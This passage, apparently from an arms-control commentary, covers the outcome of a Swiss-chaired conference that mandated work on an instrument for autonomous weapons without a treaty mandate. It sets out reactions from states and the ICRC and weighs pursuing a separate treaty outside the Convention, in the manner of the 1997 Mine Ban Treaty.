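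The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, and his government called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and said that consensus had ruled out a treaty mandate for now. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. Both reactions are understandable, since the new mandate covers an instrument itself and the previous one covered only its elements, but states could spend two years writing the instrument and still produce only another set of voluntary recommendations.

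Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention. The Mine Ban Treaty came about that way in 1997. Most states have joined it, but Russia and the United States have not. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned before the conference that moving to another forum could deepen divisions. South Korea and India also warned against splitting up the work. A separate treaty could strictly limit target profiles without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined.
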